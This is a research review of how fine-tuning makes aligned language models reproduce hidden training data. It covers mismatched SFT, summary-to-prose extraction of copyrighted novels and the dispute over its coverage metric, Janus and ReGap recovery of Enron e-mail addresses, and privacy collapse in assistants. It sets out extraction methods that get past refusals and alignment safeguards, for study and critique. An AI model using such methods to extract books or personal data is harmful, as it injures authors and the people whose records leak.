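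The 40% does not estimate the false-positive rate for mismatched SFT, because these models received the first 25 tokens of each passage and had to produce only the next 25, whereas Ko and colleagues gave no part of the passage and required 50. If anything, the 1% is reassuring about exact matches, because it suggests that models rarely complete a passage word for word unless they have trained on something very like it. But the 40% shows that a match with a document does not prove that the model trained on that document. A publisher who found its own page among the matches would need to rule out copies elsewhere on the web.

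Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also fine-tuned models to complete unseen passages, using data constructed to share no long sequence with those passages. A tester who wants a particular result could therefore still produce it when exact overlaps with the fine-tuning data are excluded. Shuffled trivia answers are very unlikely to make a model complete unseen passages by accident.

### Alignment was not measured

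Ko and colleagues write that mismatched SFT weakens a model's alignment, but they infer this from the increase in extraction. Their paper contains no refusal rate, harmfulness score or other measure of safety.

If "alignment" means only the tendency not to emit training data, the inference is trivially correct. But the tests do not show that the model would answer harmful requests it used to refuse, because the prompts were random tokens without a chat template and contained no requests. A model might continue raw text in the style of Wikipedia and still refuse a dangerous request in its usual chat format.

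Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusals, but that a warm-up like the one used here prevented most of the damage, so it is unclear how far refusals would weaken in this case. One could find out by giving the fine-tuned models a standard set of prohibited requests, with and without the chat template, and scoring the replies for coherence as well as harm.

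## Recovering novels from plot summaries, and the dispute over the measurement

With mismatched SFT, the tester cannot choose which text the model reproduces. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested for specific books instead. They fine-tuned three large aligned models to expand plot summaries into prose. The models then reproduced passages, some hundreds of words long, from copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

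The paper's headline figure, that a model can reproduce 85–90% of a book, counts matches of as few as five words. In September 2026 Cooper published a critique arguing that this measurement is invalid, though Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction. Prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases had been asking Cooper about the paper, which they hoped to cite as evidence. The current version of the paper contains evidence that the version Cooper criticised lacked, which Liu and colleagues may or may not have added in reply.

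### Expanding summaries into prose

The 81 test books are by 47 contemporary authors and range from prize-winning novels to bestsellers and popular non-fiction. Liu and colleagues cut each book into excerpts of 300–500 words and had GPT-4o describe each excerpt in about half as many words. They instructed it to mention the characters and follow the order of the original sentences.

Each training example paired an instruction to write an excerpt of a set length, with the content of the summary and in the style of a named author, with the real excerpt as the target. The researchers trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their developers' fine-tuning services, and trained a low-rank adapter for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public. They then gave the models summaries of books excluded from the training data and collected 100 outputs for each summary, sampling tokens with some randomness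 so that the outputs differed.

For 30 of the books, the researchers trained the models on other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, which were by 32 authors, they used only the works of Haruki Murakami.

Every answer in this training data fits its question, unlike in mismatched SFT. The prompts also describe a specific passage, whereas Ko and colleagues used token strings unrelated to the text they recovered. Nasr and colleagues supplied most of a page of the original when they tested ChatGPT on published books, while Liu and colleagues supplied only a description, though it can repeat some of the book's phrases.

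### How the coverage metric works

Book memorisation coverage, or bmc@k, is the share of a book's words that at least one output reproduces as part of a run of k or more words. The headline results use bmc@5. Let |B| be the number of words in the book, and let C with subscripts i and j be the set of word positions that output j for summary i reproduces in such runs. Then:

$$\mathrm{bmc@}k = \frac{1}{|B|}\left|\,\bigcup_{i}\,\bigcup_{j=1}^{100} C_{ij}\right|$$

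The formula takes a union, so a position counts only once, however many outputs reproduce it. The program compares each output with the whole book, not only with the excerpt that the summary describes. It also tries to discount phrases that the prompt supplied by removing any five consecutive words of a match that also appear in the prompt. It keeps what is left only if at least five consecutive words remain.

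Suppose a book consists of this one sentence of 15 words:

> The ferryman counted the coins twice before he let the goat climb into the boat.

The summary in the prompt is "A ferryman checks his fare twice, then allows a goat to climb into the boat." Three of the outputs contain these sentences:

- "The old ferryman counted the coins twice and sighed." This matches five words, from "ferryman" to "twice".
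- "In the end he let the goat climb into the boat, where it ate his lunch." This matches eight words, from "he" to "boat".
- "She had to ask him twice before he let the matter drop." This matches five words, from "twice" to "the".

The first two outputs cover 13 of the 15 words, or 87%. The third is about something else, but it contains the missing "before", which raises the score to 93%. None of the matches shares five consecutive words with the summary, so the program removes nothing. A book can therefore score 93% even though no output reproduced more than eight words in a row and a competent writer could have written all three sentences without having seen the book.

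The third output also joins the other two matches into a single block of 14 words. Liu and colleagues report the longest such block for each book, which can be much longer than any run in a single output. For *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o's longest block was 3,761 words, while its longest run in a single output was 467. The single-output figure is the better evidence of memorisation because it doesn't combine matches from different outputs.

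### What the models reproduced

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output covered 7.4% of a book on average and never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. The table shows the model's results on six books after fine-tuning on Murakami.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run in one output | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
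| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 words | 106 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

*Between the World and Me* and *The Client* have similar coverage, but the evidence of memorisation is much stronger for the first. The model reproduced 354 consecutive words of *Between the World and Me*, which can only come from memory. It reproduced no more than 20 consecutive words of *The Client*, a legal thriller, so nearly half of that book counts as covered without a single match near the usual 50-token minimum.

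Average coverage across the three models was 35.2% when the fine-tuning data came from the same author as the test books and 48.5% when it came from Murakami. This does not show that fine-tuning on a different author works better, because the two sets of test books differ. The Murakami tests include many more bestsellers, such as *Twilight* and *The Da Vinci Code*, and coverage was higher for books with more Goodreads ratings (a rank correlation of 0.70). Popular books probably appear more often in the pretraining data, both whole and in quotations.

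The result doesn't seem to depend on training on Murakami in particular. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five random pairings of training author and test author, and coverage was almost the same as after training on Murakami (r = 0.98). The longest runs differed somewhat more between the two conditions.

### Woolf and the synthetic stories

To find out whether public-domain training data would have the same effect, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's novels and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The results were comparable to those after training on Murakami. A customer who fine-tunes a model to write like Woolf could therefore make it more likely to reproduce Atwood's work, even if the fine-tuning data contains no copyrighted text.

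For another comparison, they used 5,736 machine-written stories, credited to an invented author. The number matches their largest Murakami training set. Coverage and long runs both fell sharply:

| Training data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic stories | 19.4%, longest run 18 words | 28.2%, longest run 64 words | 20.3%, longest run 90 words |
| Murakami | 72.3%, longest run 425 words | 70.8%, longest run 326 words | 50.6%, longest run 244 words |

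Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining. The pretraining data almost certainly included Woolf's novels, so fine-tuning on them may reactivate other text stored during pretraining, while new synthetic stories would not. This explanation is plausible, but the synthetic stories are also machine-written and less literary than Woolf's novels. Cooper suggests that training on real literary prose might make a model better at turning a detailed summary into wording like that of real books.

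Better style alone cannot explain how a model reproduces 425 consecutive words of Atwood. It could still help indirectly, if a model that writes like a novelist is more likely to produce the opening of a memorised passage and then continue it. Fine-tuning on newly written human novels would separate the two explanations, because they are literary but were not in the pretraining data.

The synthetic condition also had more effect than its low coverage suggests. After training on the synthetic stories, Gemini produced 26 runs of more than 20 words from *The Handmaid's Tale* and DeepSeek produced 11. Both models' longest runs were well above the usual minimum of about 37 words. If the models would not have done this before fine-tuning, overlap with the pretraining data helps extraction but is not necessary for it. It is hard to conclude more from only one test book.

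This matters for mismatched SFT because many of Ko and colleagues' shuffled answers were Wikipedia sentences, which were almost certainly in their models' pretraining data. The source of the answers may have affected the extraction results as much as their irrelevance to the prompts did. Repeating the extraction test with newly written answers, also shuffled, would help separate the two effects.

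### Are five words enough?

Five words is far below the usual minimum, and taking 100 outputs for every summary makes the problem worse. If a model with even odds on each word matches a given five-word phrase by luck once in 32 tries, its chance of at least one match in 100 tries is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{32}\right)^{100} \approx 0.96$$

The probability of a 37-word match occurring by chance is still less than one in a billion after 100 samples. Taking many samples is therefore harmless when the threshold is long, but it can make a chance match almost certain when the threshold is only five words.

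Cooper found 24 combinations of book and model, out of 243, in which coverage was between 20% and 51% but no output contained more than 20 consecutive words from its own excerpt. Cooper also complained that the paper did not report how long the matches were, so readers could not tell how much of the coverage came from short ones. The current version does report this. It assigns each covered word to the longest run that includes it:

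| Training data | Average coverage | 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 or more words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murakami | 48.5% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

These shares are percentages of the covered words, not of the whole book. In the Murakami tests, the covered words made up 48.5% of a book on average, so 5.6% of them is about 2.7% of the book. The 37-word minimum falls inside the 20–49 band, so the share of an average book that would meet it is between 2.7% and 5.7%. When the training data came from the same author, that share is between 0.6% and 1.2%.

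The new figures largely support Cooper's objection to the averages. A reader who took 48.5% to mean that the models had reproduced half of a typical book would overestimate the amount by about a factor of ten.

But individual books vary widely around these averages. For GPT-4o, runs of 50 or more words cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. For Gemini, they cover 41.6% of *Sapiens*. These runs presumably come from single outputs, because after the program merges the matches, only one block covers each word, so there are no competing runs from which to pick the longest. Chance cannot explain how a model reproduced two-thirds of a children's novel in runs that long. The fifth-highest figure is 24.1%, so near-complete extraction is the exception.

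### How much coverage arises by chance

The current version also has two controls for chance matches. In one, Liu and colleagues compared the text of a book with that of an unrelated book and found an average coverage of 0.9% over 90 pairs. This test is too lenient because the metric normally pools outputs totalling about 100 times the book's length, which gives far more opportunities for a chance match than one other book does.

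The more useful control compares a book with the fine-tuned models' outputs for a different book. Average coverage was 11.1% (standard deviation 4.4 percentage points), which is nearly a third of the 35.2% average for training on the same author and a bit less than a quarter of that for training on Murakami. Common phrases therefore explain a substantial part of the coverage, but not most of it.

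The same control shows that GPT-4o before fine-tuning is a poor baseline. Given summaries of the right books, it covered 7.4% of them, less than the fine-tuned models covered while writing about the wrong books. The paper's sample outputs suggest this is because GPT-4o wrote in an ornate style before fine-tuning that few novelists share, with "a complex tapestry of resilience" and trees that "stand sentinels". Training on novels made the models write more like novelists, which probably produces more matching phrases even when they recall nothing.

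The paper's tables express each result as a multiple of this baseline, so the multiples overstate the effect. For *Portnoy's Complaint*, GPT-4o's coverage rose fivefold, from 4.0% to 20.1%. But the model produced no run of more than 20 words, and 20% is only about two standard deviations above the average for the wrong book.

### Wording that the summaries supply

A summary of a different book contains none of the right names, events or phrases, so these controls do not test Cooper's other main objection, that the prompts may give away the text. The summaries are long and follow the order of the original. On average, they contain 57% of an excerpt's proper nouns and 20% of its content words.

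The trimming step removes only exact runs of five words. In the ferryman example, the summary supplied the goat and the phrase "climb into the boat", which is one word too short to be trimmed. A model could write "he let the goat climb into the boat" by following the summary, and all eight words would count as memorised.

Cooper also found an instruction in the released code that the paper had not mentioned. GPT-4o had to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail, which makes the task even more like reconstruction. From what Cooper could tell, Gemini and DeepSeek did not receive this instruction. If so, the conditions were not quite the same for all the models.

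Liu and colleagues now report a test of whether the summaries explain the results. For each of the 73,170 combinations of excerpt and fine-tuned model, they took the longest match between any of the 100 outputs and the book. They then correlated the length of this match with the overlap between the summary and the excerpt, which they measured in four ways. Every correlation was between −0.09 and 0.09.

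This is good evidence that leaked wording does not produce the long matches, but Cooper had already granted that. The doubt is about the short matches, which make up most of the coverage, and the test leaves them out because it uses only the longest match for each excerpt. Every summary also followed the same instructions, so the correlations cannot show what would happen if the summaries revealed much less.

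Outputs that quote the wrong part of the book are better evidence against leakage, because a summary can hardly supply the wording of a passage it does not describe. This evidence covers only runs of more than 20 words. Of these, 39.9% of GPT-4o's came from an excerpt other than the one in the summary, compared with 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 prompts led to the same excerpt. Excerpts that a model quoted by mistake also tended to resemble the summary in meaning, which led Liu and colleagues to suggest that models store memorised passages as a network of associations.

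Leakage could also explain part of the agreement between the models. Coverage varied similarly from book to book for all three (r ≥ 0.90), and the models largely reproduced the same words. Liu and colleagues infer that the three developers trained on much the same sources. That is plausible, particularly for the long passages, but all three models also received the same summaries, so any wording leaked in those summaries would produce some of the agreement.

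### Books published after training

A negative control that computed bmc@5 in the same way for books published after the models' training ended would capture both chance and leakage. If those books scored 12%, leakage would add almost nothing to the 11.1% from common phrases, but if they scored 30%, most of the average coverage in the tests that trained on the same author would be a false positive. Cooper asked for this control, and neither of the two controls that Liu and colleagues report can replace it.

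The closest available comparison is GPT-4o's result after training on synthetic stories. When given the right summaries for *The Handmaid's Tale*, the model produced no run longer than 18 words, the same as before fine-tuning, but its coverage rose from 6.3% to 19.4%. Leaked wording, common phrases and short fragments of memorised text could all have contributed, and the metric does not separate their effects.

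An earlier version of the paper described this condition as "near-zero extraction". Cooper replied that the paper cannot treat 19.4% as close to zero in a control and as evidence that a model has memorised a fifth of a book in a main result. The current version instead calls the gains in coverage "marginal", which still understates them, since the score tripled.

The missing control, a set of new books for comparison, matters much less for the long runs, because chance and leakage are not realistic explanations for a passage of several hundred words. A match with a novel is also stronger evidence than the matches with standard web text in Ko and colleagues' results, because few texts contain a page of *Coraline* unless it was copied from the book.

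It is less clear where the models got the text. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web pages, totalling more than eight trillion tokens, for the 50 longest runs from each book. About 61% were missing when the search required an exact match, including punctuation. Ignoring capitals and punctuation reduced this to 26%. Of the runs of more than 150 words, roughly 13% were still missing. Since 80 of the 81 books appear in known pirate collections, Liu and colleagues argue that some of the models were trained on complete pirated copies. They acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial, and the drop from 61% to 26% shows that an exact search can miss many passages because of small differences in capitals or punctuation, such as curly quotation marks.

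### Llama 3.1 before and after alignment

Meta published both the base and the aligned version of Llama-3.1-405B, its largest Llama 3.1 model, so Liu and colleagues could measure coverage of the same books at three stages:

- The base model reached 92.0%, with up to 2,680 words together.
- The instruction-tuned model covered between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book.
- After further fine-tuning on Murakami, the instruction-tuned model covered between 49.7% and 80.3%.

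Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning data were entirely in English.

This is the most direct evidence in the paper that alignment hid memorised text without removing it. The base model shows that the text was in the weights before alignment, but ordinary prompting no longer drew much of it from the instruction-tuned model. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels then recovered a good deal of other authors' text, which those novels could not have supplied. With GPT-4o, one has to infer from the fine-tuned model's output that the text was in the weights before alignment.

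Earlier experiments on Llama 2 followed the same three stages and recovered less, but they measured shares of outputs or tokens instead of shares of a book, so the figures are not directly comparable. The larger recovery in Llama 3.1 may come from the model's size, prompts that point to a particular passage, or the five-word threshold.

The weakness of bmc@5 affects the three stages unequally. It hardly matters for the base model, because a block of 2,680 words is far too long to match by chance, even if several outputs contributed to it. The instruction-tuned model's scores of 10.5–24.5% overlap with those of fine-tuned models writing about the wrong book, so the instruction-tuned model may have recalled very little or nothing in some cases.

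The 49.7–80.3% after fine-tuning is the hardest figure to interpret. Training on novels raises the number of chance matches, and the summaries may have leaked wording. Judging by the wrong-book control and the synthetic stories, these two effects might account for 10 or 20 points of the rise, but probably not all of it. However, if the matches had the same mix of lengths as in the main Murakami tests, most of the recovered coverage would again consist of runs of fewer than ten words. The evidence that fine-tuning increases recovery is therefore convincing, but it doesn't establish that more than half of the hidden text was recovered. Reporting the share of each book in runs of at least 37 words, at all three stages, would give a much better estimate.

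The stages may also not be fully comparable. A base model has not been trained to carry out requests, so the same prompt may suit it less well than it suits the aligned model. That would tend to lower the base model's score, which makes 92.0% more striking, but it also means that the differences between stages do not measure the effect of alignment alone.

### Cost, and what a court might make of it

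Cooper's remaining objection is that the paper did not give the cost of the experiments. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs for GPT-4o alone would have cost about $11,500 to $14,400, or roughly $140 to $180 per book, and the fine-tuning only about $300. Cooper raised the omission with the lead author in March 2026, before the paper came out. The current version mentions cost as the reason for testing only GPT-4o before fine-tuning, but gives no figure there.

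The cost of extraction doesn't affect whether GPT-4o memorised *Coraline*, but it matters to the paper's suggestion that users could, "with little effort", extract copies good enough to replace the originals. Cooper answers that the output is a patchwork of fragments scattered among text that is not in the book. A user would need the book to find the fragments and put them in order, and the summaries in the prompts also came from the book. Someone who already has the book has no reason to spend $140 extracting it. This objection seems decisive for a book like *The Client*. For *Coraline*, the fragments would add up to something much closer to the novel, but the user would still need a copy to write the summaries.

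United States courts have not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copies of the photographs in its training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under that test, a book that a model writes out from a short opening would probably count as a copy. A book that emerges only after fine-tuning, from hundreds of detailed summaries and 100 attempts at each, might not, even if the weights encode both books equally well. Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, connect the same facts to fair use. Courts that allowed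 Google to scan whole books relied partly on its security measures, so evidence that fine-tuning defeats a developer's safeguards could weaken a fair-use defence whether or not the model itself is a copy.

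## Recovering names and e-mail addresses with matched exposure controls

A model can guess an e-mail address without having memorised it, unlike a passage of several hundred words from a novel. Many employees of Enron, an American energy company, had addresses like john.smith@enron.com, so anyone who knows the pattern can work out an address from a name. If fine-tuning makes a model produce more correct addresses, it may have restored memorised ones or only taught the model the pattern. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li and colleagues tried to separate these effects by applying the same fine-tuning to two matched models, only one of which had been trained on the addresses. Fine-tuning increased the number of correct addresses only in that model.

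### Janus: using real records to recover others

*The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of recovering personal data by fine-tuning. Its method, Janus, assumes that the tester already has a few real records from the training data and wants the rest.

Most of their experiments used GPT-2, an early open model from OpenAI. To study Enron addresses, they first trained it on the company's e-mails, which a US regulator had made public, and then on Wikipedia text until it had largely lost the ability to give people's addresses. They then fine-tuned it on 30 sentences of the form "the email address of John Smith is", each followed by a real address, and asked it for other people's addresses. They did the same with two other kinds of record. The table shows how many targets the largest GPT-2 model got right.

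| Target | Before Janus | After Janus |
|---|---|---|
| All addresses in the Enron e-mails | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Addresses outside enron.com | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places linked to people in European court judgments | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers linked to usernames | 0.06% | 2.08% |

Chen and colleagues warn that the regular format of company addresses may inflate the first figure, and it probably does. About a third of the addresses were outside enron.com, so if both rates are right, Janus recovered about half of the company's own addresses and under 4% of the others. In another test, fine-tuning clearly taught the model what kind of address to write, since all 50 fine-tuning examples had yahoo.com addresses and so did nearly 90% of the addresses the model then produced.

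The social security numbers are better evidence of recall because nobody can guess a nine-digit number from a username, although the rate is low, at 2.08% of the 1,618 numbers, or about 34.

In the best-known result, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the correct address for 699 of 1,000 people in the Enron e-mails after fine-tuning on ten pairs of names and addresses through OpenAI's service. Prompts designed to get past its refusals had recovered none. But Chen and colleagues did not know whether OpenAI had trained the model on these e-mails, and a capable model might learn the company's address format from ten examples and guess the rest. Llama-2-7B gave no correct Enron addresses even after fine-tuning on 100 pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta had left the e-mails out of its training data, which would mean that exposure matters. But zero is suspiciously low, since a model that had learned the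 format from 100 examples should have guessed at least a few addresses correctly.

The experiments did not include a GPT-2 model that was given the same 30 pairs without first being trained on the Enron data. Its score would have shown how many addresses a model can guess after seeing some examples.

### How many addresses can a model guess?

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined the guessing problem in three multilingual models whose training data are public. They did not fine-tune the models. For each target s, such as an address, and prompt p, they calculated how much of the target the prompt gives away:

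$$c(s,p) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest run of characters the two share, and |s| is the length of the target. Suppose the prompt names Alice Smith, and we compare only the part of the address before the @, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The score is 1 for "alice.smith", because the name contains all of it. The score is 5/6 for "a.smith" and 2/8 for "quince47", where the longest shared run is "ce".

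When the researchers gave the largest model a name and asked for the e-mail address, it was right about 0.06% of the time. Roughly 80% of the correct answers across the models were Gmail addresses, and for the largest model, the part before "@gmail" had an average overlap of 0.95 with the name. When the prompt revealed enough about an address, the models also produced correct addresses that were not in their training data. They gave almost no correct answers for targets with little overlap.

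Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated how much personal data models memorise. That seems right for studies that counted every correct address as memorised. But restricting the test to targets with little overlap also discards addresses that are both guessable and memorised. If a model gives "alice.smith" for Alice Smith, we can't tell from the overlap whether it memorised the address or only guessed it. An exposure control can keep such addresses in the test, because both models can guess them equally well.

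### Training a model on its own answers

Li and colleagues particularly needed such a control because they derived each name from its address, so that an address beginning "alice.smith" became the record of a person called Alice Smith. They trained six open models on 3,000 of these pairs from the Enron e-mails, then on Wikipedia text that contained none of the 100 target pairs. Direct recall fell, but the models could still give between 21 and 55 of the target addresses. An address counted as recovered if it appeared in full in the model's reply.

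Their recovery method, ReGap, needs no real records because it gets its data from the model under test. For each name, the model writes its most probable answer and five randomly sampled ones. A program removes duplicates and malformed answers but doesn't check whether any are correct. The unchanged model then scores the remaining answers, and the 50 with the lowest loss per token become the training data for a new low-rank adapter. Akkus, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, had already warned about the privacy risks of fine-tuning on generated data.

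The table gives the number of target addresses recovered out of 100, averaged over three runs where there was randomness. "Random" means 50 answers drawn at random from the same pool, and "real pairs" means 50 genuine records, as in Janus.

| Model | Before | Random | ReGap | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
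| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 50.3 | 53.3 | No matched run |

ReGap raised recall in all six models, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Much of the gain came from training on the model's own answers, however they were chosen, since random selection also helped every model. Choosing the answers by loss rather than at random made a large difference only in GPT-2 Medium and Large.

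The smallest gain, six more addresses out of 100 for Qwen3-1.7B, may be due to chance. A sign test gives p ≈ 0.03 if the model gained six addresses and lost none, but p ≈ 0.15 if it gained nine and lost three.

In this version of the experiment, the tester knows the targets' names. The models could still recall some of the addresses, so their answers could include correct ones, and training on those might simply reinforce them. To rule this out, Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-2 Medium and Large with invented names that matched nobody in the data. None of the generated answers was a target address. Recall still rose from 42% to 57.3% in GPT-2 Medium and from 55% to 69.0% in GPT-2 Large.

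Li and colleagues tested another variation that is close to mismatched SFT. They shuffled the queries so that the answers no longer belonged to the names in them, and GPT-2 Medium recovered 63.0% of the targets, the same as with the correct queries. When they replaced the queries with a generic one that named nobody, recall was 41.0%, about the same as with no fine-tuning. The training data therefore had to contain names and addresses, but they did not have to be correctly paired. Mismatching made no difference to recall in this case, whereas Ko and colleagues attribute much of their method's success to it. The two experiments differ too much to settle whether mismatching helps, because shuffled addresses are still the right type of answer to the question and shuffled trivia answers often are not.

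### Why other people's records can help

Li and colleagues compare gradients to explain why a model recalls a real person's e-mail address better after training on the addresses of people who do not exist. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, so training lowers the loss by moving the weights in the opposite direction.

Let L_T be the average loss on the target records, and let g_T be its gradient before the fine-tuning. Let g_S be the gradient of the loss on the fine-tuning examples. After one training step of size η, the target loss satisfies:

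$$L_T(-\eta g_S) \le L_T(0) - \eta\,\langle g_T, g_S\rangle + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert g_S\rVert^2$$

L_T(0) is the target loss before the step. To calculate the term in angle brackets, we multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. It is positive when the two losses mostly call for the same changes. The last term is a penalty for large steps, and β limits how quickly the gradient of the target loss can change along the way. The target loss is certain to fall if:

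$$\langle g_T, g_S\rangle > \frac{\beta\eta}{2}\,\lVert g_S\rVert^2$$

Suppose a model has only two weights. The first affects how it turns any name into an address, and the second affects one particular person. Let g_T be (2, 1), g_S be (2, −1) and β be 1. The gradients have the same sign for the first weight and opposite signs for the second, so the term in angle brackets is 4 − 1 = 3. The squared length of g_S is 5. With a step size of 0.5, the target loss falls by at least 1.5 − 0.625 = 0.875, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing about the target. With a step size of 2, the penalty is larger than the benefit, so the inequality no longer guarantees that the target loss falls.

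The argument shows that recovery without real records is possible, but not that it happened this way. In a later analysis of GPT-2 Medium, Li and colleagues measured how closely the gradients aligned, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Real pairs scored 0.805, and answers chosen by an earlier version of ReGap scored 0.633. Randomly chosen answers scored only 0.029, yet in the main experiment training on random answers raised the same model's recall by 11 points. The initial direction of the gradients therefore seems to explain only part of the recovery.

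Li and colleagues prove that training a model on its own answers would give an average gradient of zero if the answers were a fair sample of what the model would write and the loss counted each complete answer in the ordinary way. ReGap deliberately favours probable answers, both when generating them and when selecting them, so training makes those answers even more probable.

A lower loss also does not guarantee a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of the right token rises from 0.40 to 0.41, while the probability of a wrong token rises from 0.35 to 0.45. The loss falls, but a model that picks the most probable token now gets the answer wrong.

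### The same adapters on two models

The inequality could hold in a model that had never seen the targets, if training on other addresses made it better at guessing the targets' addresses. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second GPT-2 Medium in the same way, but left the 100 target pairs out of all of its training. They then attached the adapters already trained on the first model, without generating new answers or doing any further training.

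| GPT-2 Medium | No adapter | Random answers | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen the targets | 42% | 53% | 63% |
| Had not seen the targets | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The three ReGap adapters brought the exposed model to 60%, 64% and 65%. The unexposed model stayed at 13% with every adapter.

The 13% is what a model can guess without exposure to the targets. It could have learned the usual format from the other Enron pairs, and the names contain most of the letters in the addresses. Guessing may explain a similar share of the exposed model's score, but it cannot easily explain the rise. If the adapters had contained the target addresses, or taught a better general rule for turning names into addresses, the unexposed model should also have improved. The gap between the models grew from 29 to 50 points, so something the exposed model learned from the target records must have contributed.

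One weakness of this comparison is that the adapters were trained on the exposed model, so they may work less well on the unexposed one. The unexposed model's score of exactly 13% with every adapter might even mean that they hardly affected it. The 2,850 non-target pairs could be used to check this. If both models learned these pairs and the adapters improve recall of them in both, the adapters do work on the unexposed model. Another useful test would be to run ReGap from the start on the unexposed model, because learning from its own answers might improve its guesses.

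Guessable formats could still have helped the exposed model. Given the name Alice Smith, a faint memory of whether the address has a full stop or an underscore, and of what comes after the @, might be enough. Suppose the exposed model gives the right address a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.45, while the unexposed model gives them 0.05 and 0.80. An adapter that moves 0.05 from the wrong address to the right one corrects the first model and leaves the second model's answer unchanged. This would produce the pattern in the table even if the exposed model had never stored a complete address. The control is good evidence that exposure mattered, but it does not show how much of each address came from memory.

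### Where ReGap recovered little

The effect disappeared when the addresses could not be inferred from the names. Li and colleagues paired invented names with random 12-character strings, and GPT-2 Medium memorised 95% of the targets. It could reproduce only 1% after the Wikipedia training, and still only 1% after ReGap. Either the later training had erased the strings, or they were still there and ReGap could not recover them. Both explanations are consistent with the idea that ReGap depends on patterns shared across records, since one random string cannot be used to predict another.

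An experiment with real addresses outside enron.com suggests that ReGap can miss information that another method recovers. An earlier, three-round version of ReGap raised recall only from 46.0% to 46.7%, while fine-tuning on real pairs raised it to 80.7%. The experiment had no unexposed model for comparison, so some of the larger rise could come from better guessing.

In a separate dataset, Li and colleagues took both names and addresses from the headers of Enron messages, so that the names no longer came from the addresses. ReGap produced the largest gain here, raising GPT-2 Large from 29% to 84%. This gain is also the least clean, because between 25 and 27 of the 50 training answers selected in each run were correct target addresses. The fine-tuning data therefore supplied part of what the test counted as recovered.

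ReGap also failed after Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model away from specified answers. After moderate NPO, ReGap raised GPT-2 Medium's recall only from 71.0% to 71.3%. After stronger NPO, recall stayed at 32.0%. This is encouraging for NPO, but it concerns one small model and one recovery method. NPO may have removed the addresses, or it may have hidden them in a way that ReGap does not reverse.

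All the main results come from models with at most about 4 billion parameters and one set of Enron addresses. Li and colleagues also trained the models on these addresses in a dedicated stage, whereas a commercial model's training data might contain a private person's address only once among trillions of tokens. The recovery rates are therefore weak evidence of how many real addresses someone could recover from a commercial model.

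### Privacy collapse: disclosing what is in the prompt

Fine-tuning can also make a model disclose personal information that it never memorised. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that receive private information as part of their input, such as a user's e-mails or notes from earlier conversations. Suppose an assistant can see a fertility clinic appointment in a user's calendar, and she asks it to move a meeting with a colleague. It should propose another time without giving the reason. If it mentions the clinic, it has copied that information from its input and misjudged what to disclose.

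To find out what kind of training causes such mistakes, the researchers had GPT-4o mini generate two sets of answers to the same 3,000 office requests. The assistant used any relevant files or messages freely in one set and asked for permission first in the other. Both sets completed the tasks equally well, and neither contained an obvious breach of privacy. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned models on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which a model has to choose whether to share something.

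Models trained to use information freely lost 70.2% of their original accuracy on average, while those trained to ask first lost less than 1.5%. The paper reports that accuracy fell from roughly 90% to between 6% and 12%. This does not quite fit its largest relative drop of 98.1%, which would leave less than 2%, but both figures show a large decline. Because the requests were the same in both conditions, the difference must come from the answers.

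Ordinary datasets had smaller effects. Fine-tuning on conversations about people's feelings reduced accuracy by 24.3% in GPT-4o mini and 20.4% in GPT-4.1 mini. Customer-support conversations reduced it by 17.1% and 18.9%, and even code that prints its internal variables reduced it by about a fifth. School maths problems had almost no effect. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. The models' scores on it changed by at most 2% after training on the emotional or customer-support conversations, so a developer who checked only for lost refusals would miss the problem.

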